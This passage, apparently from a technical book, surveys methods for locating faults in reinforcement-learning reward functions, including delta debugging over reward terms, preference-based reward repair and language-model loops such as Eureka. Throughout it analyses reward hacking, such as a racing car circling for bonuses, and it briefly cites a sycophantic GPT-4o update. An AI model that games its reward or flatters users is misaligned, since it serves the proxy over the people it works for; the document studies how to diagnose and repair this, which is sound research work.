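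Researchers already apply Shapley values in reinforcement learning to the state features that an agent observes. *ReShap* uses them to explain a policy's decisions. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) also uses them to divide an agent's expected return among those features. A trained policy generally has no defined action when a feature is hidden. Removing a reward term is easier to define, because the term is left out of the reward calculation, but finding the effect requires a new training run.

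If $v(C)$ were the number of points by which circling beats finishing, each term's Shapley value would be its own contribution to that lead, which is −10 for G, +16 for K, +16 for F and −4 for T. Value decomposition gave these same differences at the finish line without any retraining. The Shapley value adds information only when a term's effect depends on which other terms are present, as it does when $v$ indicates whether the car circles.

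Even then, the designer cannot tell from the values which terms to delete. Suppose the car circled only when the reward contained both K and F. Each would again receive ½, because whichever was added second would start the circling. Deleting either term would then stop the circling, but in the real example the designer has to delete both. The responsibility measure that Navaratnarajah and colleagues propose distinguishes the two cases by giving each term ½ in the real example and 1 in the other.

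The exact calculation also requires many training runs. Four terms have 16 subsets, including the empty one, and Lunar Lander's nine terms have 512. With ten seeds per subset, Lunar Lander would need 5,120 runs, compared with 100 for the original reward and nine single deletions. Sampling random orders would require fewer runs but give only an estimate.

### How delta debugging works

*Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) presents delta debugging, a method for shortening inputs that make programs fail. The submitted draft, Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, describes a crash in the Mozilla web browser that followed 95 user actions on a page with 896 lines of code. Using 139 automatic tests, delta debugging reduced these to three actions and one line that still crashed the browser.

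A test fails if the original problem occurs, passes if the program works, and is unresolved if the result is unclear, for instance because the shortened input is invalid. For the racing car, circling is a fail, finishing is a pass, and anything else is unresolved.

The algorithm starts with a set of elements that fails and proceeds as follows:

1. Split the set into $n$ parts of similar size, beginning with $n = 2$, and test each part alone. If a part fails, keep only that part and return to the start with $n = 2$.
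2. If no part fails, test what remains after removing each part in turn. If one of these larger sets fails, keep it and continue with $n - 1$ parts, or two if that is more.
3. If nothing has failed, double $n$, up to one element per part, and repeat.
4. Stop when every part is a single element and removing any of them loses the failure.

The result is 1-minimal, meaning the set fails but removing any single element stops the failure. A smaller failing set may still exist, because removing two elements together might preserve the failure even though removing either one alone stops it. Guaranteeing the smallest possible set would require testing all $2^n$ subsets.

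The next table shows the algorithm applied to the racing reward. The designer deletes the term that the first search finds, sees that the car still circles, and searches again among the remaining terms. Zeller recommends the same procedure for programs with several causes of failure.

| Test | Terms in the reward | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | G, K, F, T | Circles | The fault is present |
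| 2 | G, K | Circles | Discard F and T |
| 3 | G | Finishes | Try the other part |
| 4 | K | Circles | First search returns {K} |
| 5 | G, F, T | Circles | Deleting K is not enough |
| 6 | G, F | Circles | Discard T |
| 7 | F | Circles | Second search returns {F} |
| 8 | G, T | Finishes | Deleting K and F works |

The second search also needs the result for G alone, which the designer already has from test 3. Repeating that test would bring the total to nine.

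In the worst case, one search takes $n^2 + 3n$ tests. For four terms, that is 28 tests, while testing every subset once and storing the results takes only 16. The worst case is smaller than the number of subsets, $2^n$, only when there are six or more terms. With nine terms, it is 108 tests, compared with 512 subsets. If a single term causes the failure regardless of the other terms, one search needs at most $2\log_2 n$ tests, or six for nine terms. Delta debugging is therefore most useful for rewards with many terms, though the racing example shows that one search may not be enough.

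In the search-agent experiments in *What Broke & Why*, the run without the grounding reward ended when it ran out of memory. The book treats this as moderate evidence that grounding was essential. Delta debugging would class the result as unresolved, because running out of memory is not the behaviour under investigation and could have another cause.

### Smallest causes and smallest cures

Delta debugging returned {K}, but deleting K did not stop the car from circling, because F also causes circling on its own. Delta debugging searches for a minimal cause, which is a smallest set of terms that produces the circling without the other terms. To repair the reward, the designer needs a minimal cure, which is a smallest set of terms whose removal stops the circling. The racing reward has two minimal causes, {K} and {F}, and one minimal cure, {K, F}.

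If adding terms never stops the unwanted behaviour, any set of deletions that stops it must include at least one term from every minimal cause. If two terms each cause the behaviour on their own, the designer must delete both, but if they cause it only in combination, deleting either is enough. A designer who deletes all the terms that one search returns, and no others, will delete too few in the first case and more than necessary in the second.

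A designer can also search directly for a change that stops a failure. Zeller did this with GCC, a C compiler that crashed on a short program. The crash disappeared when he turned on all 31 of the compiler's optional optimization settings, so at least one of them prevented it. He reversed the test, treating "no crash" as the result to preserve, and after seven tests found one setting that prevented the crash by itself. That setting can change what a program calculates, so he removed it from the list, searched again, and found another after seven more tests. The remaining 29 settings did not prevent the crash.

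For the racing car, the reversed search starts with a set of deletions and drops any that the car doesn't need in order to finish. The designer wants to keep the goal term, G, so the search covers only K, F and T. Deleting all three leaves G, and the car finishes. The car also finishes when only K and F are deleted, so T can stay. It doesn't finish when only K or only F is deleted, so the search ends with {K, F}. Counting the test of the original reward, this takes five tests instead of the eight needed to try every combination.

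Deleting a term can remove the unwanted behaviour but be as unattractive a fix as Zeller's first compiler setting. In the pandemic simulation, for example, deleting the public-health term would end the early lockdowns. The test therefore has to check that the agent behaves as intended, not just that the symptom has gone.

The reversed search can also trim a repair that already works. *PreciseCoder* (2026), which trains language models to fix code, finds the smallest part of each edit that still repairs the fault and uses it to judge how precise the edit was. A designer who got a good policy after making five changes to a reward could search in the same way for the smallest set of changes that still produces a good policy. The other changes might be harmless, or they might cause trouble later.

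### Comparing with a reward that worked

Often the designer has an older reward that trained a good agent, and can search the edits between the old and new versions instead of the terms. Zeller developed delta debugging for the same problem in ordinary programs (*Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?*, 1999), after a new version of the debugger GDB stopped working properly with his own software. The two versions differed in 178,000 lines, and his prototype found the responsible change within a few hours.

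The algorithm applies half of the edits to the old version and tests it, then does the same with the other half. If either half fails, the search continues inside it. If both pass, the failure must need edits from each half, so the algorithm searches each half in turn while keeping all the edits from the other half applied.

Suppose an older racing reward contained only G and T, and the car learned to finish. Someone then made four edits:

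- A added a checkpoint bonus of 0.5.
- B added a very small penalty for driving near a wall.
- C added a forward bonus of 0.1.
- D raised the time penalty from 0.04 to 0.05.

With all four edits, circling earns 15 and finishing earns 13, ignoring the tiny wall penalty. The car finishes with only A and B, and also with only C and D. Adding A to C and D makes it circle, so A is one of the responsible edits and B is unnecessary. Adding C to A and B also makes it circle, so C is the other. It takes four tests to find the pair, and undoing either edit stops the circling.

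OpenAI suspected this kind of fault in its sycophantic GPT-4o update. Zeller's algorithm can find such combinations even when they are large. In his example, eight changes cause a failure only when all are present, and the algorithm needs 14 tests. OpenAI has not reported running such a search, and each test would require retraining a large language model.

Searching over edits can find faults that deletion tests cannot. An edit may change a weight, loosen a condition or remove a term, so the search can trace unwanted behaviour to the removal of a useful term. It still cannot detect that a term is missing if nobody ever wrote it. Edits may also depend on each other. If one introduces a variable that another uses, testing the second without the first would produce code that does not run, so Zeller recommends keeping related edits together for as long as possible.

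### When the same reward gives different results

All these searches assume that each test result is correct, but the same reward can produce a car that circles with one random seed and a car that finishes with another. A wrong result can do more damage in a search than in a single experiment, because the designer uses it to choose which rewards to test next.

Suppose one training run gives the right verdict with probability 0.8. A search with eight tests and one run per test would get every verdict right with probability $0.8^8$, or about 0.17. Training five agents per reward and taking the majority verdict raises the accuracy of each test to

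$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.8^k\,0.2^{5-k} \approx 0.94.$$

All eight tests are then right with probability 0.62, and together they require 40 training runs. Using 15 seeds per test raises the probability to 0.97 but requires 120 runs.

These figures assume that every test is equally reliable, which is unlikely. Circling leads by 18 points under the original reward but by only 2 after K is deleted, so small differences in training are more likely to decide the second case. It would make sense to use few seeds where the results agree and more where they are split.

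Engineers who test robots and other machines in simulators have a similar problem, because the same test may fail on one run and pass on the next. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, adapted delta debugging to such tests. They run the original test many times, group its failures by type and choose the most common type. They then run each shortened test 30 times by default. They keep it only if it fails about as often as the original, according to Fisher's exact test, and its failures have similar characteristics, according to the Mann–Whitney test.

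Training on each of the eight racing rewards 30 times would take 240 runs. Valle and colleagues also found 30 repetitions too slow for long simulations, so they developed a faster method. It accepts a shortened test after a single run if the failure resembles the original ones. Otherwise, it runs the test 30 times before rejecting it. It stores earlier versions so it can go back if a reduction turns out to be wrong, and it checks the final version with repeated runs.

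Valle and colleagues tried both methods on software that assigns lifts to passengers and on a small rover that follows a track using a camera. The faster method had a lower median running time in all six lift scenarios and on all three tracks, although the difference was statistically significant in only three of the nine cases. It also tended to shorten the tests more. The shortened tests reproduced their failures more reliably than the originals. The researchers suggest that random differences have more time to build up in long simulations, so cutting the irrelevant part makes the outcome more predictable.

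That benefit may not carry over to rewards. Removing a reward term does not shorten training, and if the term was helping the agent explore, removing it could make the results more variable. Repeating uncertain tests and storing earlier candidates carry over more easily.

The statistical rule would need adjusting for small numbers of seeds, because with few runs, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists. Suppose the original reward produces circling in all five runs and a shortened reward in only two of five. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.17, so a rule that accepted any shortened reward whose results did not differ significantly from the original's would treat the two as equivalent.

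### When deletion creates a different failure

Deleting shaping terms can leave an agent that learns nothing useful. In the search above, the car trained with G and T was expected to finish, but without K and F to guide it, in practice it might never reach the goal. The designer would then see a car that neither circles nor finishes, and could wrongly conclude that K and F did not cause the circling.

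One solution is to start training from an agent that can already finish sometimes, as the security-agent experiment did by starting every version from the same trained model. This makes the comparison fairer for a weak reward, but the test then shows whether the reward would preserve or improve a skill, rather than whether an agent could learn it from scratch. If the starting agent already circles, it might also keep circling only because training has not yet removed the habit.

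The definition of failure must also be precise. With T alone, the best of the four behaviours is to crash as soon as possible, which loses 0.1 points, compared with 1 for finishing and 5 for circling. Suppose the designer counts any unfinished race as a failure and lists the terms in the order T, F, K, G. Delta debugging would test {T, F}, which produces circling, and then {T}, which produces a crash. It would return the time penalty as the cause, even though that term discourages circling. Recording the crash as unresolved avoids this mistake.

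Zeller observed the same effect when he shortened random inputs that crashed Unix programs. For one program, the shortest crashing input had 2,121 characters when any crash counted, but it triggered a different fault. When he required the crash to happen at the same point in the code, the shortest input had 6,749 characters. The equivalent precaution for a trained agent is to compare recordings of its behaviour, since a low benchmark score could come from circling, crashing or standing still.

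### When the fault is a weight

Deleting a term sets its weight to zero, which may be a much larger change than the repair requires. Suppose the designer has already deleted F. If each checkpoint pays $k$, finishing earns $9 + 4k$ and circling earns $20k - 5$, so finishing earns more when $k$ is below 0.875. The designer could therefore keep most of the checkpoint bonus.

If F keeps its original weight, no positive value of $k$ would work, since finishing earns $13 + 4k$ and circling earns $15 + 20k$. The designer could instead reduce both bonuses by multiplying them by $s$. Finishing then earns $9 + 8s$ and circling earns $40s - 5$, so finishing is better for any $s$ below about 0.44. Delta debugging identifies which two terms to change, but deleting them would remove help that the car needs early in training. These limits apply only to 100-step episodes, since longer episodes would give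 a circling car more time to collect the bonuses.

Deletion tests can point to the wrong term when the fault is a weight that is too small. One example is the reduced prize for large treasures planned in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*. Deleting the prize for small treasures might stop the agent from staying near them, which would wrongly suggest that this prize was the fault. Deleting the prize for large treasures would make the problem worse. Searching the edits made since the last working version would find the changed number.

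Another fault planned for the same game is reward clipping, a common technique that limits the size of rewards during training. Clipping can give the agent the same reward for a large treasure as for a small one, even though the reward function has the right values. Deleting reward terms would not reveal the cause, so an edit search should include changes to the training code.

### Getting by with fewer training runs

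The simplest way to run fewer tests is to predict some of the results. Many versions of delta debugging rely on monotonicity, the assumption that if one set fails, every larger set containing it also fails. So if a set passes, all its subsets pass too, and the search can skip them. Delta debugging also traditionally assumes that a failure has only one independent cause and that every test has a clear result. The racing reward violates the single-cause assumption, and unstable training often makes test results unclear.

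Monotonicity is doubtful for rewards because some terms oppose the unwanted behaviour. It holds for circling in the original racing reward, but not with the smaller bonuses from the edit example. With those bonuses, a reward containing only K makes the car circle, because circling earns 10 points and finishing earns 2. Adding G makes the car finish, because finishing then earns 12 points and circling still earns 10. If a search tested G and K together first, the car would finish, and the search might skip K alone and miss that it causes circling.

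Tao and Xue (2025), in *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment*, make the skipping depend on how well the assumption has held so far. Their method keeps a count $M$, which starts at zero. Each time it finds a failing set, it adds 1 if no larger set containing it has passed, and subtracts 1 if one has. When monotonicity predicts that the next set will pass, the method skips it with probability

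$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-M}}.$$

At first, it skips half of such tests. After three confirmations with no violations, it skips 95% of them.

On 30 C programs, the method ran 80.5% fewer tests on average than Chisel, an established tool, and took 59.2% less time on the programs that finished within three hours. It also took 22.0% less time than a newer tool, ProbDD, because it chose each test faster, but it ran 13.0% more tests. That speed advantage would be negligible for rewards, where each test is a training run that takes far longer than choosing what to train. ProbDD might therefore be the better starting point, although nobody has compared the two methods on rewards.

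Tao and Xue also found that their method sometimes skipped tests it should have run. While reducing one program that exposed a compiler bug, it skipped four tests that would have triggered the bug, and its final program was 1.3% larger than Chisel's. In three of the four, removing code let the compiler optimize more aggressively, which exposed the bug. Removing a goal bonus can similarly expose circling. In a reward with few terms, one wrongly skipped test could change the diagnosis.

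A designer can also reuse the tests that a search has already run. *Extending Delta Debugging Minimization for Spectrum-Based Fault Localization* (Kapugama, 2026) introduced DDMIN-LOC for cases where a programmer has only one failing input. Delta debugging produces many shorter versions of that input, some of which pass. DDMIN-LOC records which lines of the program each version runs and uses the results to calculate suspiciousness scores. On 136 small programs, a programmer using its best variant usually had to inspect fewer than 20% of the executable lines. Scoring statements without also considering the conditions in the code gave results close to random. Kapugama excluded programs whose results varied between runs.

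Reward terms could be scored in the same way, by whether they were present in the failing tests. In the eight racing tests, Ochiai gives F a score of 0.82, K 0.71, G 0.67 and T 0.47. The two responsible terms, F and K, rank first, but G is close behind because the search happened to keep it in most of the failing rewards. With Jaccard, the formula that worked best for DDMIN-LOC, K and G tie at 0.50. The scores require no further tests, but they are weaker evidence than the test results themselves, in which the car finishes with G alone and circles with K alone.

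A fast approximate test can save more time. *SkillReducer* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that shortens the written skills that agents consult. Each skill has a description that helps the agent decide when to use it. The tool divides this description into clauses and uses delta debugging to find a small set that still leads a model to choose the right skill over several similar ones. Each simulated choice takes about two seconds. The tool then tries the shortened description in a real agent. If the description fails there, the tool restores the most useful deleted clauses, up to three, and returns to the original if that doesn't help. Across the 600 skills tested, descriptions became 48% shorter on average.

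A reward designer could use the same two stages, searching with short training runs or small networks and checking the result with full training. The final check would be essential, because Pan and colleagues found that small and large networks can learn different behaviour from the same reward. The search could also wrongly discard the responsible term, and checking only the remaining terms would not recover it. SkillReducer deals with this by restoring deleted clauses, and a reward search would need a similar step.

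Using value decomposition first can reduce the number of tests. Its predictions at the finish line already suggested removing K and F together, so the designer could first test the reward with only G and T, then restore K and F one at a time to check that both deletions are necessary. This takes four tests instead of eight, counting the original reward. With five seeds per test, that is 20 training runs, and the chance that every verdict is right rises from 0.62 to 0.79.

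## Correcting a reward function from human preferences

The searches described so far try out changes to the reward's code. Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, leaves the code unchanged and adds a learned correction to the reward. It identifies the situations in which the reward is wrong, but not which term makes it wrong.

The corrected reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in state $s'$ is

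$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

where $r_{\text{proxy}}$ is the designer's reward and $g$ is the correction, a neural network. In principle, a correction can repair any reward, because $g$ can be the whole difference between the reward and the intended objective. PBRR is useful when that difference is simpler than the objective itself. If the reward is wrong in only a few situations, correcting it should take fewer human judgements than learning a reward from nothing.

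### The repair loop

Each round has five steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward, which in the first round is the designer's own.
2. Record episodes from this policy and from a reference policy.
3. Pair every episode from one policy with every episode from the other, and ask a person which of the two is better.
4. Discard the old correction and fit a new one to all the preferences collected so far.
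5. Add the new correction to the designer's reward and start again.

The reference policy can be an older controller, a set of hand-written rules or a policy that imitates a few human demonstrations. It has to behave differently from the trained agent, even if it isn't good, because comparing one circling episode with another would never reveal that finishing is better.

### Why the correction mostly takes reward away

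PBRR assumes that the higher an episode's return, the more likely people are to prefer it. If $\hat r(\tau)$ is the corrected return of episode $\tau$, the probability that a person prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ is $\sigma(\hat r(\tau_1) - \hat r(\tau_2))$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. If the corrected return of $\tau_1$ is 2 points higher, this probability is 0.88.

For each pair, let $\tau_b$ be the episode the person preferred and $\tau_w$ the other one. Let $D$ be the set of all pairs, $D^+$ the pairs that the designer's original reward already ranks correctly, and $D^-$ the pairs it ranks wrongly. Training chooses the correction that minimizes

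$$-\sum_{D}\log\sigma\big(\hat r(\tau_b)-\hat r(\tau_w)\big) + \frac{\lambda_1}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\big[g(\tau_b)^2+g(\tau_w)^2\big] + \frac{\lambda_2}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-} g(\tau_b)^2$$

where $g(\tau)$ is the total correction over an episode. The first part is small when the corrected reward ranks the episodes as the person did. The second discourages any correction to episodes that the designer's reward already ranks correctly. The third applies to the pairs it ranks wrongly and discourages changes to the better episode, so the cheapest way to fix the ranking is to lower the worse one.

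In the racing example, circling earns 35 points and finishing earns 17, but a person prefers finishing. Subtracting 20 from the circling episode puts finishing ahead by 2 and incurs no penalty from the third part. Adding 20 to the finishing episode gives the same lead but incurs a penalty of $400\lambda_2$, if this is the only misranked pair.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose this asymmetry because most known cases of reward hacking involve a reward that is too generous to something. It also affects what the agent tries next. Suppose an agent has to choose one of four routes, and the reference policy always takes route C:

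| Route | Designer's reward | True value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 6 |
| C (reference) | 4 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 9 |

The agent first takes A, but the person prefers C. If the correction lowers A below 4, the agent next tries B, which is better than C. If the correction instead raises C above 10, the agent copies the reference policy and never tries anything else.

Something similar happened in one of their experiments, a grid world in which a robot has to water tomatoes. The reference policy visited only three of the tomato cells. When the researchers fitted the correction with only the first part of the formula, the correction raised the reward for the reference policy's moves, and the agent copied those moves without exploring the rest of the grid.

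The table also shows that corrections can stop before the agent finds D, the best route. Once the agent takes B, the person prefers B to C and the designer's reward also ranks B above C, so nothing prompts another correction. The agent never finds D because the designer's reward undervalues it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a similar failure. They also reduce $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows. This makes it easier to raise rewards later, but it doesn't help with a route that neither policy takes.

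### Supplying a missing term

Unlike deleting or reweighting terms, a correction can make up for a missing one, because $g$ is in effect a new term.

The reward in the pandemic task omits political cost, and the reference policy imitates strategies that governments used in the real pandemic. When the trained agent keeps restrictions high despite few infections, a judge who cares about political cost will tend to prefer the reference policy's episodes. The correction can then subtract reward only in those situations. The health term remains, so the agent still has a reason to control the disease.

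Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested PBRR in a traffic simulation, where they deliberately removed the part of the true reward that favours higher vehicle speeds. PBRR repaired the reward after one round of preferences.

The correction can depend only on the state, the action and the next state. If the political damage from a lockdown also depended on how close the next election was, and the agent's observations did not include the date, the network could learn only an average effect.

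### Results on four tasks

The main experiments used four tasks with known faults. They simulated the preferences from each task's true reward because asking experts for so many judgements would have cost too much.

| Task | Fault in the designer's reward | Preferences per round | Result for PBRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic restrictions | Omits political cost | 6,241 | Better than the alternatives |
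| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of treatment before health | 1,521 | Better than the alternatives |
| Highway merging | Measures average speed instead of commuting time | 361 | Matched learning from scratch |
| Watering tomatoes | Counts tomatoes as watered when the robot stands at a sprinkler | 361 | Better than the alternatives |

One alternative was to learn the whole reward from preferences, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Another, proposed in *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), kept the designer's reward but penalized the agent for departing from the reference policy's usual behaviour. The others combined this penalty with a learned reward or learned a correction differently.

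With three seeds per method, PBRR performed much better than all the alternatives after two rounds in every task except highway merging. The researchers later ran the methods that learn from preferences with six more seeds. In the same three tasks, PBRR was significantly better than each of those methods in at least one round, and none of them was significantly better than PBRR in any task after preferences had been collected.

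Learning a reward function from scratch could recreate the fault in the circling car example. After 1,800 preferences in the tomato task, the learned function rewarded the robot for entering any cell with a tomato, when it should have rewarded only the first visit. The robot stayed in one cell and collected the reward repeatedly.

PBRR needs an informative reward to start from. It failed to reach near-optimal performance in the tomato task when it started with a randomly generated one. Replacing the reference policy with a random policy left the results largely unchanged. Doubling the noise in the preferences made results in the tomato task worse. With doubled noise, a judge who had been right about a given pair 90% of the time was right only 75% of the time.

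The insulin task shows how much PBRR's correction depends on whose preferences it uses. Pan and colleagues had used the same simulator with the two rewards reversed, treating the patient's expected costs as the true objective and health risk as the flawed substitute. With preferences based on cost, PBRR would correct the reward in the opposite direction.

The corrected rewards could also be used to train new policies from other seeds. Training for longer than in the repair loop gave equal or better results in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but performance in the insulin task eventually got worse. This was probably because longer training led the policy into situations that the preference comparisons had not covered, where the correction was unreliable and the designer's flawed reward still applied. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training new policies for the same number of steps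 as during the repair.

### A guarantee relative to the reference policy

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proved that if two successive rounds produce the same policy, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy under the true objective. Suppose rounds 5 and 6 produce the same policy. In round 5, a person compared the policy's episodes with the reference policy's, and the reward for round 6 is consistent with all of those judgements. Because the policy is optimal for that reward, none of its episodes can rank below a reference episode, so the person cannot have preferred any of the reference episodes.

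The proof needs strong assumptions:

- Training finds the best policy for the corrected reward.
- The preferences contain no errors, and they depend on how far each episode's actions fall short of the best possible ones, rather than on its total reward.
- The corrected reward, fitted by the same rule, agrees with every preference.
- The recorded episodes include everything that either policy might do, and the person compares every pair.
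- The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink to zero over time.

The experiments did not meet all of these conditions, because the simulated preferences were noisy and based on total reward. The guarantee is also only as strong as the reference policy. In the example with four routes, it holds even for an agent that settles on B and misses D. With a random reference policy, it ensures only that the agent will do no worse than chance.

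A second version of PBRR can explore beyond the two policies. If the true return is a weighted sum of known features, this version's total shortfall from the best policy over $T$ rounds provably grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. The experiments on the four main tasks did not use it, because the necessary calculations are intractable there.

### Residual reward models

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, also add a learned correction to an existing reward, but mainly to help robots learn from fewer preferences. Their corrected reward is

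$$\hat r(s,a) = r^0(s,a) + r'\big(s,a,r^0(s,a)\big)$$

where $r^0$ is the existing reward and $r'$ is the correction. The correction network receives the existing reward's value as an input, and its output always lies between −1 and 1. It could not cancel a reward of 10 for a single bad step, so Cao and colleagues scale down existing rewards that vary too widely. They fit the correction using only the preference part of PBRR's formula, compare short segments of 50 steps, and do not use a reference policy.

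In tests on eight simulated tasks with ten seeds each, the method outperformed PEBBLE, an established method that learns a reward from preferences alone. On a button-pressing task with 10% of the preference labels reversed, a robot with a hand-written starting reward succeeded 98.8% of the time, compared with 16.0% for one that learned from preferences alone. The method reached 100% on this task even when the starting reward had the wrong sign, because the correction learned to reverse it. On a door-unlocking task, however, learning was slower with a reversed starting reward than with no starting reward.

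When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this approach on the tomato task, it performed poorly. The agent headed for the sprinkler, and all the comparisons were between its own episodes. Episodes in which it watered more of the tomatoes along the way were preferred, so the correction raised the reward for that part of the grid and the agent never explored the rest. The researchers suspect that Cao and colleagues did better because their starting rewards already led the robot towards its goal, though that wouldn't explain the success with the reversed reward. The test also used a different training algorithm and whole episodes instead of short segments, so it was not an exact replication.

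Cao and colleagues also used 400 preferences from five human volunteers for a window-opening task, and the robot learned faster than it did with PEBBLE. In some comparisons, most volunteers preferred the segment with the lower true reward because the other looked clumsy. A simulated judge that used the true reward would usually have chosen the clumsy one, which is a reason for caution about the results on PBRR's four tasks.

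### From a correction to a faulty term

PBRR has good experimental support as a way to repair a reward function, but it does not fully diagnose the fault, because a designer cannot tell from a neural network which term is faulty.

In the racing car example, the correction must subtract about 20 points from the circling episode to rank finishing higher. If the car's observations show how long it has been driving, the correction could subtract 1.25 at each of the 16 extra checkpoints or 0.25 on each of the 80 extra forward steps. Both subtract the same total and fit the preference equally well, but the first seems to locate the fault in the checkpoint bonus K, and the second in the forward bonus F. Comparing shorter segments, or episodes that differ only in the number of checkpoints or only in the number of forward steps, could help to distinguish them.

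A designer can still use the correction as a guide. Applying $g$ to recorded episodes takes little computing, and the designer can then list the steps where it subtracts the most, or compare its average value when each condition in the reward code holds and when it doesn't. In the pandemic task, large deductions when restrictions are high and infections are low would suggest what the reward had left out. The designer could then write the missing term by hand and retrain without the network to see whether that term is enough. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not check whether the correction in that task resembled the political cost they had omitted.

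Cao and colleagues asked GPT-5 to write a reward for a simulated walker, but the robot learned more slowly with it than with a simple reward for staying upright. The generated reward summed terms for speed, posture and height, so a robot that stood still could collect half of the maximum, whereas the true reward multiplied posture by speed. The learned correction had to work against this fault, but the researchers needed to compare the two formulas in the code to identify it.

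Other methods keep the learned reward readable by restricting it to a weighted sum of named features. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses language models to propose the features, such as the share of the population in critical condition and the severity of restrictions. The system then generates pairs of outcomes that differ in at most two features and learns the weights from preferences between them. This method builds a new reward instead of repairing an old one, but a designer could compare the two term by term.

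*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) identifies features whose importance is unclear from a person's demonstrations. If someone shows a robot how to carry a cup and always keeps it upright, but carries it past a laptop at widely varying distances, the robot cannot tell whether the distance is unimportant or the person wasn't paying attention to it. The robot then names the feature and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of detection to choose which preferences to ask for. Both methods start from a list of candidate features, so the robot will never ask about political cost if it is not on the list.

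## Language models that rewrite reward functions in a loop

PBRR does not change the designer's reward code and instead learns a correction that people cannot read. Since 2023, researchers have also automated the designer's routine of checking the result of a training run, editing the reward code and training again, using a language model to make the edits. These edits are ordinary code, so each one shows which term, weight or condition the model treated as the problem.

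### The common loop

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, fits 14 such systems into one framework, called BIRD. Most of them repeat the same steps:

1. A language model reads a description of the task, often with the simulator's source code, and writes one or more reward functions. If the simulator came with a reward of its own, the model does not see it.
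2. The system discards code that does not run. Some systems also discard rewards that look unpromising.
3. An agent learns a policy from each remaining reward.
4. The system evaluates the policies, using a benchmark score, a person's opinion or another model's rating.
5. It selects the best reward, or a few good ones.
6. The language model receives the selected reward with some feedback and writes new versions.

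A benchmark score is enough for choosing between reward functions, but revising one also requires some idea of what is wrong with it. In the interactive version of Text2Reward, an early system, this comes from a person who watches videos of the trained policy and types comments, which the language model uses to rewrite the reward code. Most later systems replace the person with automatic feedback.

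Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) point out in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* that somebody still has to define the benchmark score. In their system, LEARN-Opt, language models also write the performance measures from a description of the task.

### What Eureka's statistics can locate

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the fully automatic form of the loop. In each round, GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions. The system trains a policy on each and returns the reward with the best benchmark score to GPT-4, along with a summary of the policy's training. Each search has five rounds and each task gets five searches, so one task could take up to 400 training runs. Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks.

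Eureka's diagnosis comes from the separate components of the reward. Each generated function has to return the value of every component as well as the total. The system records these values at intervals during training and gives them to GPT-4 with the success rate, the episode length and three rules for reading the numbers:

- If the success rate is always near zero, GPT-4 must rewrite the whole function.
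- If a component hardly changes, the prompt explains that "RL is not able to optimize this component as it is written". GPT-4 may rescale the component, rewrite it or discard it.
- If some components are much larger than the others, GPT-4 must rescale them.

This feedback requires no extra training. When Ma and colleagues removed it and gave GPT-4 only the benchmark score, the average result on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%, with larger losses on the more complex robots.

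The rules can find a term that the agent never learns to collect, or one that is much larger than the rest. They work less well on the circling car. Its success rate is zero, so the first rule calls for a complete rewrite without locating the fault. The goal bonus G stays at zero throughout training, so the second rule flags it and allows GPT-4 to discard the only term that rewards finishing. K and F end at 20 points each, far above the others, so the third rule flags these two responsible terms, but it does so because of their size. It would also flag the Humanoid robot's bonus for staying upright, which is large but has little influence on most of the robot's actions. GPT-4 would also have to guess how far to reduce K and F, since halving both would not be enough.

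No rule covers a term that the agent optimizes well but in the wrong way. The values of such a term rise steadily during training, just as they would if everything were working. One of the rewards that Ma and colleagues print as an example, for turning an object in a robot hand, shows how little the numbers can reveal. It subtracts a penalty for spinning the object too fast. When the speed $v$ is above 0.5, the penalty before weighting is

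$$e^{-5(v-0.5)}.$$

This is 0.61 at a speed of 0.6 but only 0.007 at 1.5, so the penalty almost vanishes when the object spins fast. If the recorded penalty fell towards zero during training, the hand might have learned either to turn the object gently or to spin it as fast as possible. GPT-4 therefore couldn't find the mistake from the statistics, but it could by reading the formula.

A person's comments can provide information that the statistics lack. Ma and colleagues also had someone describe what was wrong with a humanoid's running, and GPT-4 revised the reward based on that description. The new policy ran a little more slowly, but a large majority of 20 viewers preferred it to the one from the automatic search.

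### Testing a reward on stored episodes

CARD, a system from 2025, tests a new reward before training an agent on it. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, CARD keeps episodes from earlier rounds and checks whether the new reward gives the successful ones higher returns than the failed ones. If it doesn't, the language model has to revise the reward first. Knox and colleagues' check on driving rewards similarly compares returns for good and bad behaviour.

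The original racing reward would fail this test because it gives circling the higher return. It would still fail with only K or only F deleted, but would pass with both deleted. The test therefore works, without any training, in the case where deleting one term at a time doesn't fix the behaviour. It doesn't identify which term is wrong, but a designer could run it on every subset of terms in a few seconds.

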